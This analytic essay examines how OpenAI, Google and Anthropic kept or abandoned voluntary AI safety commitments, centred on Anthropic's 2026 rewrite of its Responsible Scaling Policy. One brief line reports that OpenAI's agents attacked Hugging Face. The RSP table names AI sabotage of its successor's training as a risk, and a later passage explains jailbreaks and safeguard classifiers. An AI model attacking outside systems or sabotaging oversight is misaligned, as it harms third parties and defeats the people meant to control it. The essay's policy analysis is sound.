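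Anthropic said the law would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic openly removed its pause commitment from the RSP.

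## How OpenAI, Google and other AI companies have treated their pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting what the models could do. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

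In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

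| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. They did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many got those points only because they made no models that generate either.

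Anthropic has a fuller safety identity than OpenAI but scored one indicator lower. The clearest divide was by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Its six members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Joining the forum may reflect a concern for safety, but its members are also leading developers with plenty of staff to write safety documents, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly use other developers' models.

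The scores measure what companies disclose, so they can understate or overstate what companies do. A company might guard its model weights well but not say so, because describing the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and news reports, and they gave credit for constructive steps even if a company did other things that contradicted them. OpenAI therefore earned the point for advancing safety research, even though journalists reported that, during the period scored, it denied its best-known safety team the resources it had promised.

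### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that wanted everyone to benefit from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

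OpenAI made an unusual promise to help a competitor that shared its values and was close to building AGI first. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it later cited this promise as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI could decide for itself whether a competitor met those conditions. Its business deals may also have made the promise harder to keep. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of a New Yorker investigation, describes a provision that let Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, block mergers.

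In April 2026, Altman set out five new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but did not mention the charter's promise to stop competing. He wrote only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with other developers to solve safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the promise to stop competing still applied.

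OpenAI's mission statement also became less specific, and the 2024 version dropped all mention of safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring. Writers noticed these changes, but there is little sign that customers or investors withheld business or funding because of them. The charter's promise was so far from taking effect that nobody could identify a day when OpenAI broke it.

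### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. This looked like a costly signal, because computing power was scarce and other teams wanted it too.

OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised, according to about six people familiar with the team who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team got far less, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* puts the actual share at 1% to 2%, the same range Florida alleges in its lawsuit. One of Kahn's sources said the problems began before the board crisis of November 2023, while others said they got worse after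 it.

The wording made the promise hard to check. The same team could not find out whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company and was still keeping it. On that account, OpenAI would have reinterpreted the pledge rather than simply failed to keep it. However, OpenAI made the pledge when it announced the Superalignment team, and many people understood it to be for that team.

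On the 5% reading, the pledge would soon have required only a small share of OpenAI's computing power, because it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, 5% of the original amount would have been 2.5% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after three. OpenAI apparently fell short in the first year, when the pledge required the largest share. The chance of notice and blame in the earlier formula was small until members of the team left and talked to journalists.

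### The directors against the staff

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted against him, had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint. Altman had complained to her that the paper could damage OpenAI while a federal regulator was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic research. She later alleged that Altman had misled other directors to try to remove her from the board, and that this added to their distrust of him.

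The dispute went beyond the paper. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had disagreed with Altman about how quickly to commercialize products and how to limit harm to the public. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), Sutskever and others compiled memos describing what the New Yorker's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to the unofficial summary, directors also learned that safety panels had not approved some features of GPT-4, although Altman had assured them that the panels had. If so, OpenAI's board, like Boeing's regulator, relied on the people it was overseeing for its information.

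In March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board found instead that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The crisis is therefore a better test of whether a board can remove a chief executive it distrusts than of whether it can enforce a particular safety commitment.

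Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was credible. Many employees were loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little, saying only that he had not been consistently candid. They also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

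Altman was back within five days. Toner, Sutskever and a third director who had voted against him lost their seats. Sutskever had already signed the staff letter and, according to Kahn, said he "deeply regretted" his part in the dismissal. Staff had withheld, or threatened to withhold, what is in theory most damaging for a lab to lose, but they used the threat against the people who were supposed to protect the mission.

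### The departures of 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, left within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Leike joined Anthropic.

More researchers left OpenAI over the summer, including John Schulman, a co-founder, who also moved to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company's leaders, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. They did not all leave for the same reasons, but Leike's criticism and his choice of employer are fairly strong evidence that a safety identity helps a lab recruit some researchers, and that a lab can lose them by breaking its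 promises.

Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticizing the company or even acknowledging that the ban existed, and let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they broke these terms. Employees who refused to sign were told they would also lose their vested shares. Such terms make outsiders less likely to learn that a lab has retreated from its commitments, which weakens the reputational penalty for retreating.

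When Vox, a news site, reported on the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company changed the paperwork. OpenAI conceded within days, whereas the Superalignment team never got its promised computing power. The terms were clear, almost nobody defended them, and dropping them did not slow any research.

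### A clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for an adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

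These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match rivals, and having to announce the change would make it harder for a lab to relax its safeguards quietly. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. The third is also easier to meet when a rival has already created most of the danger, because one more unsafe model then adds less to it, so one careless developer could give several careful ones a reason to lower their standards.

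OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework moved the risk that models could manipulate people's opinions out of the framework and into the company's other policies. Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the revision, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. The analysis also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models at the highest danger level, Critical.

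### OpenAI pauses some training

OpenAI reached that level in 2026, after a summer of changes to its safety staff. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke left in July as the company merged safety with research. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI and the newspaper agree that separate senior staff handle subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity.

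OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted some training for two weeks. The halt affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many experiments with Astra remained paused until they met stricter security rules.

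OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research as a result, and estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. Because the 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of Critical models, the pause is also evidence that a written commitment can affect what a lab does under competitive pressure.

It is hard to know how much credit the commitment deserves. OpenAI had just suffered a humiliating security failure and had practical and legal reasons to prevent another, whatever its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that the company was rewriting the framework just as its models approached the highest thresholds. It is too early to call the revision a retreat, because OpenAI said it wanted to cover more of the training process and the new text could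 be stricter.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards it needed for release. Astra was on sale within days. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing users were straining its computing capacity. New customers had more than replaced any who left over the break-in and the researchers' warnings.

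OpenAI's leaders called for restraint that would apply to every lab. Jakob Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a company post of 30 November that called for common limits and for developers to prove their safeguards adequate before exceeding each one. OpenAI did not specify the first limit or the evidence a lab would need to exceed it. The plan does not require OpenAI to slow down until other labs agree to it.

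### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's founders put the motto "Don't be evil" in their 2004 letter to prospective shareholders and said the company would forgo some short-term gains to do good in the world. Like BP's "Beyond Petroleum", the motto was too vague for the company to clearly violate. In 2018 Google removed it from the preface to its code of conduct, leaving one mention at the end, and the change had no obvious effect on its business.

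Google's employees could still appeal to the motto. In early 2018 they learned that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. They argued that Google's history and motto set it apart from Microsoft and Amazon, and that the work would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". About a dozen employees resigned.

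In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later it published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed it to work with armed forces in other areas. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles.

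Google gave up little by leaving Maven. An executive told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Even at the $250 million a year that some internal emails anticipated, it would have brought in less than 0.2% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Losing or failing to recruit a few good researchers could easily have cost more. The protest shows that staff who can cite their company's well-known identity can win a clear commitment when the company has little to lose.

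Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Google promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer ruled out weapons. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military uses a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, so even a manager who once insisted on such a promise may later consider it a mistake.

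Human rights groups criticized the decision, and so did employees on Google's internal message boards. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% the next day. But the company had also just announced disappointing cloud sales and plans to spend $75 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, which gave investors ample reason to sell regardless of the pledge.

Google's rivals had already relaxed similar rules. OpenAI deleted a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. An engineer who objected to Google's change had fewer large AI companies to move to than in 2018. The Pentagon had also become a more attractive customer, and in July 2025 it awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

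### What staff can enforce

The next table sets the penalties that can be observed beside what happened to each business afterwards.

| Retreat | Who objected | What they withheld | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI falls short on computing power, 2023–24 | Leike and other safety researchers | Their labour, which some took to Anthropic | ChatGPT's weekly users doubled to 200 million between November 2023 and August 2024 |
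| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals, 2025 | Outside researchers and campaigners | Nothing that can be measured | Weekly users rose from about 500 million to 800 million in six months |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | Employees and human rights groups | At least five DeepMind staff resigned, and about 300 sought to join a union | Alphabet's revenue rose by 15% in 2025, to about $403 billion |

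Demand for AI was growing so quickly that these companies might have gained even more customers if they had kept their promises. The figures show only that any penalty was too small to stop that growth. They are less informative about staff, because a lab can hire as many people as it loses without replacing their expertise or willingness to object.

Whether employees get their way depends on more than how many of them take part. About 5% of Google's workforce helped to win the weapons pledge in 2018. The 300 DeepMind employees who turned to a union in 2025 made up roughly 15% of its London staff, but they did not get the pledge back. By then Google was competing with OpenAI for the most important market in its industry, so employees had less reason to think that management would listen. Google had also dismissed about 50 workers in 2024 over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli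 government, which gave employees more reason to fear for their jobs.

Staff also have their own interests, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Even an employee who worries about safety may prefer a delayed precaution to a crisis that destroys the company.

Resignations may weaken this form of enforcement over time. Leike and Kokotajlo hurt OpenAI by leaving and told the public why they left, but the company also lost two of the people most likely to object to its next retreat. Their replacements knew what kind of company they were joining. A researcher who stays can keep arguing, but must also keep doing the work that a resignation would withhold.

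By July 2026, many employees were asking governments to help make a slowdown possible, which they could not get a single employer to do. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not threaten to resign. They asked for an option to slow the whole industry, which would spare each lab from choosing between keeping its promises and keeping up with competitors.

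## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models, or delay releasing them, if it could not protect them well enough. This is the most direct test so far of whether a public safety identity can keep a lab to its commitments, because Anthropic was known for safety and this was its best-known promise. The test is imperfect because the company had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise, so nobody knows what it would have done.

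### The promise of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It put its model Claude 2 at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of somebody deliberately causing mass deaths. Anthropic would then need better security against theft before training the model further, and better safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

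On the second page, in bold type, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow these rules. It would test its models every three months and at each fourfold increase in their effective computing power. If a model failed a test and the required security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It would resume only once the security was in place or the result proved to be a false alarm. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

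Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect". The commitment was clear by the standards of the field because it specified the test, the trigger and the consequence. Its weakness was that Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the company said it expected most changes to be incremental.

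### How the escape clause widened

| Version | When Anthropic could proceed with weaker safeguards | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
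| 3.0, February 2026 | In most circumstances, unless it was clearly ahead or all its close rivals were careful | Explain its reasoning in a public report |

In a footnote to its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic rejected competitors' conduct as an excuse for lowering its standards. It said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too, citing the risk of a "race to the bottom."

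A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) came close to reversing this by letting an ordinary competitor trigger the escape clause, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to a danger that somebody else had already created. Yet the summary on the opening page, which did not mention this exception, still described the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The same words appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite.

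Anthropic also made smaller changes. From October 2024 it could respond to a missing safeguard with temporary measures, such as blocking some of a model's answers, if these gave the same level of assurance. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats ASL-3 was meant to address did not require protection against them. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 protections.

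### What staff told outsiders

When one critic complained that Anthropic had not said clearly when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold type. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

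Hubinger says he meant only that the text stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. But Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. Thomas prefers the new policy to the old one, so he had little reason to exaggerate how firm the old promise had sounded.

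Anthropic had been through a similar dispute before. Ruben Bloom, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that it had committed not to "push the frontier", meaning it would not release models more capable than anyone else's. Anthropic had held back the first Claude, which would have made this easy to believe. By early 2026, Mowshowitz thought its models and its coding tool, Claude Code, were clearly the most advanced available. People who objected were told that Anthropic had never made such a promise. Habryka acknowledges that most of the evidence for the promise is in private conversations, so outsiders cannot settle who is right.

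Anthropic's pause commitment was in writing and anybody could look it up, so the company could not benefit from the promise and later deny having made it, as a company can with an unwritten one. Anthropic still abandoned the commitment, but the written text made the retreat much harder to hide.

### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its test results were ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that the later safety levels might require protections no company could build alone.

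Anthropic's central argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It warned that if a careful lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans whatever its rivals do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
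|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as those it already has | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| An AI system sabotages important work, such as the training of its successor | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
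| AI automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test its models' behaviour | A strong argument that even state-backed attackers and company insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic changed its starting point for future protections, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. The company did not lower any protection it already had. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with less demanding safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

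Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which at first meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control, it will delay if necessary to match their precautions.

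In these situations a delay would harm Anthropic least, because either nobody could overtake it quickly or its rivals would face similar burdens. The policy does not promise a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic therefore kept the parts of the promise that it was most likely to honour, which is consistent with the prediction in the earlier analysis of escape clauses.

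### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic now relies mainly on public disclosure in place of the pause commitment. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must describe how the models could cause a catastrophe, what Anthropic has done to prevent this, how much risk remains, and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk.

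If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to its rivals, it must also describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These requirements preserve some of what the 2024 escape clause demanded, since Anthropic would still have to admit publicly that it was going ahead with something dangerous. But it would no longer be making an exception to its own rule.

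Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to find better attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme have found. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and says it will grade its own progress. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to meet them.

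### Revisions from April to July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to delay. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and the sentence obliges the company only to consider a pause. Later that month it gave the trust more power over outside reviews, including the power to request one even if the usual conditions were not met. In May it changed its definition of a model that could help create new biological or chemical weapons.

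Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), with changes made in July, requires the company to disclose, in general terms, every redaction in a public Risk Report. But Anthropic no longer has to show the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance and must instead show it to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said that as it grew, some information had become too sensitive to share more widely. The change matters because Anthropic had relied on employees to object if the public version left out too much.

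The July revision also clarified when AI counts as having automated AI research. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely kept progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed by half, because it wants to identify the point at which progress speeds up dramatically. The promises to delay and the automatic outside reviews both depend on this threshold, so a narrow definition could postpone them. The trust can request a review earlier, which partly offsets this.

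None of these revisions restored a general promise to pause. In the prospectus for its share sale, published in October, Anthropic likewise said that most measures to slow AI development should apply to the whole industry.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so he has a large indirect financial interest in its success. But he did not change his views to suit his employer. Habryka, one of the policy's harshest critics, says that Karnofsky had always described the RSP as a weaker commitment than other employees did.

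Karnofsky says the original policy could work without anyone regarding it as unbreakable, because a company that had publicly linked a standard to safe development would be embarrassed to fall short and would work hard to avoid that. He also hoped that companies' voluntary practices would become a model for regulation and help people agree about the risks. He says he never expected the policy to lead to a long voluntary pause.

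Karnofsky's best evidence that embarrassment can work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for signs of weapons work. Engineers had to run them cheaply on every relevant product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partners that sold access to Claude had to use them too. He believes these teams, which had other priorities, would have cooperated less without the RSP. When somebody later proposed weakening the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

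This is the case's clearest example of a public promise changing what a lab did. It comes from an insider who wanted the RSP to look useful, though he admits he is not sure the result was worth all the effort. The promise was also easier to keep because Anthropic could meet the standard at what it called a reasonable cost and never had to stop training to do so.

But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher levels within two years, and staff understood that the company would then have to protect the models against hackers working for governments. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes the strongest such security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirements in time except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be similar. By the earlier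 estimate, a three-month pause could cost Anthropic up to $5.4 billion, so a pause lasting years would probably cost far more than any penalty for breaking the promise.

Karnofsky argues that the prospect of such a pause also made it harder to be honest about risk. Everyone involved had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because finding that it had would halt the company. He expects more honest reports now that they don't trigger a penalty Anthropic considers unreasonable. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, because people work towards those and find ways around impossible ones.

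Karnofsky also doubts that a unilateral pause would make the world safer. He thinks some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and Anthropic would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. A lab that is winning the race may be more persuasive when it asks everyone to slow down. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not trust himself to define them in advance.

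Some people ask why anyone should value commitments that a company can revise at any time. He replies that revising this one was slow and difficult. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. He would like future revisions to meet some resistance, though less than he faced, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits instead of presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong.

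That last request conflicts with his account of why the RSP worked. A company feels embarrassed about missing a standard only if people hold it to what it said. If they judged every revision purely on its merits, a promise would give the company no additional reason to act. Mowshowitz makes much the same point about how the old commitments were enforced: "if you break the commitments, people will get mad at you".

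### What the critics say Anthropic owes

Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks it would be strange to do so merely because of the RSP. He objects to Anthropic having made the promise at all, and he thinks people should hold it accountable for breaking it even if that was the right decision.

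Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the commitment. He still thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He rejects the idea that removing the core of the policy was just another update to a living document. The text supports him, since Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental changes and had reserved substantial loosening for an extreme emergency.

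The critics also accuse Anthropic of benefiting from a misunderstanding it did not correct. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, argues that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, attract recruits who cared about safety, and promote voluntary policies when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas accepts that the RSP played some role in recruitment, though he thinks talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. He disputes the claim about regulation, because the company hoped its voluntary commitments would become the basis for law. Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it.

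The admission about recruitment matters to the theory of safety identities because, if some researchers joined expecting Anthropic to pause, the company earned part of its safety premium from a promise it later withdrew. It keeps the benefit of the work they have already done. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the threat of losing future recruits could still have made Anthropic keep its promise, but only if those recruits were worth more to the company than the freedom to continue training.

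Habryka and Mowshowitz both object when employees describe the contents of version 3.0 as commitments. Mowshowitz thinks only statements of intent remain, because Anthropic has shown that it will rewrite a promise it comes to regret. Thomas holds the company to a narrower obligation, saying that it follows whichever policy is in force and that people should criticize it loudly when it does not. That obligation still has some value, because a lab that must announce a change before acting differently cannot retreat in secret. But the public gets little time to react, because version 3.0 lets Anthropic publish changes on the day they take effect, whereas in 2023 it promised to publish them beforehand.

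Chris Painter of METR liked the plan for public risk reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### Why GovAI's authors became more positive

Williams and Freund agree with the critics that the pause commitment had some force. They argue that it "raised the reputational stakes" of releasing a model without adequate protection, because doing so would have attracted intense public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk in a published report and explains why it is going ahead anyway. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports.

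Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more favourable as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause had made the promise conditional since 2024. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it could have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open change with reasons and some new measures in return. They were particularly pleased that the Risk Reports would cover models Anthropic used internally, since these can be dangerous before they are released.

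Their change of mind resembles the results of the experiments on presidents, where a good reason reduced the penalty for going back on a promise. But they are not typical of the audience, and most people will never read a long policy document. Competition is also a weaker excuse than new information.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have gone further by promising a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the goals in its Roadmap, or by requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models. Both would have been fairly light burdens. As things stand, they write, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

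### What the retreat cost

Anthropic's reputation suffered immediately. According to Mowshowitz, almost all the mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from the company's core safety promises. *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that Anthropic had dialled back its commitments, and *Time* wrote that it was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it was making "any kind of U-turn".

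Williams and Freund report that some people who follow AI safety closely also lost confidence in Anthropic's commitments. One reader of Mowshowitz's article wrote that he would no longer take any of the company's statements at face value. He was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than OpenAI for caring less about safety. The harsher punishment he described fits the research on car recalls, in which well-regarded manufacturers suffered more for their defects.

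It is much harder to connect the retreat to money or staff:

| Audience | What happened later in 2026 | What it says about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters | Any customers who left were too few to stop rapid growth |
| Investors | They bought a record $81.3 billion of shares in November | The retreat did not keep Anthropic from raising money, though it may have affected the price in either direction |
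| Staff | Coxon, who had joined for the company's safety reputation, resigned and spoke of how competition made safety work hard to protect | The complaint resembles the reasoning behind version 3.0, but the rewrite may not have caused the resignation |
| Outside graders | The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+ | Anthropic kept its lead over other labs |

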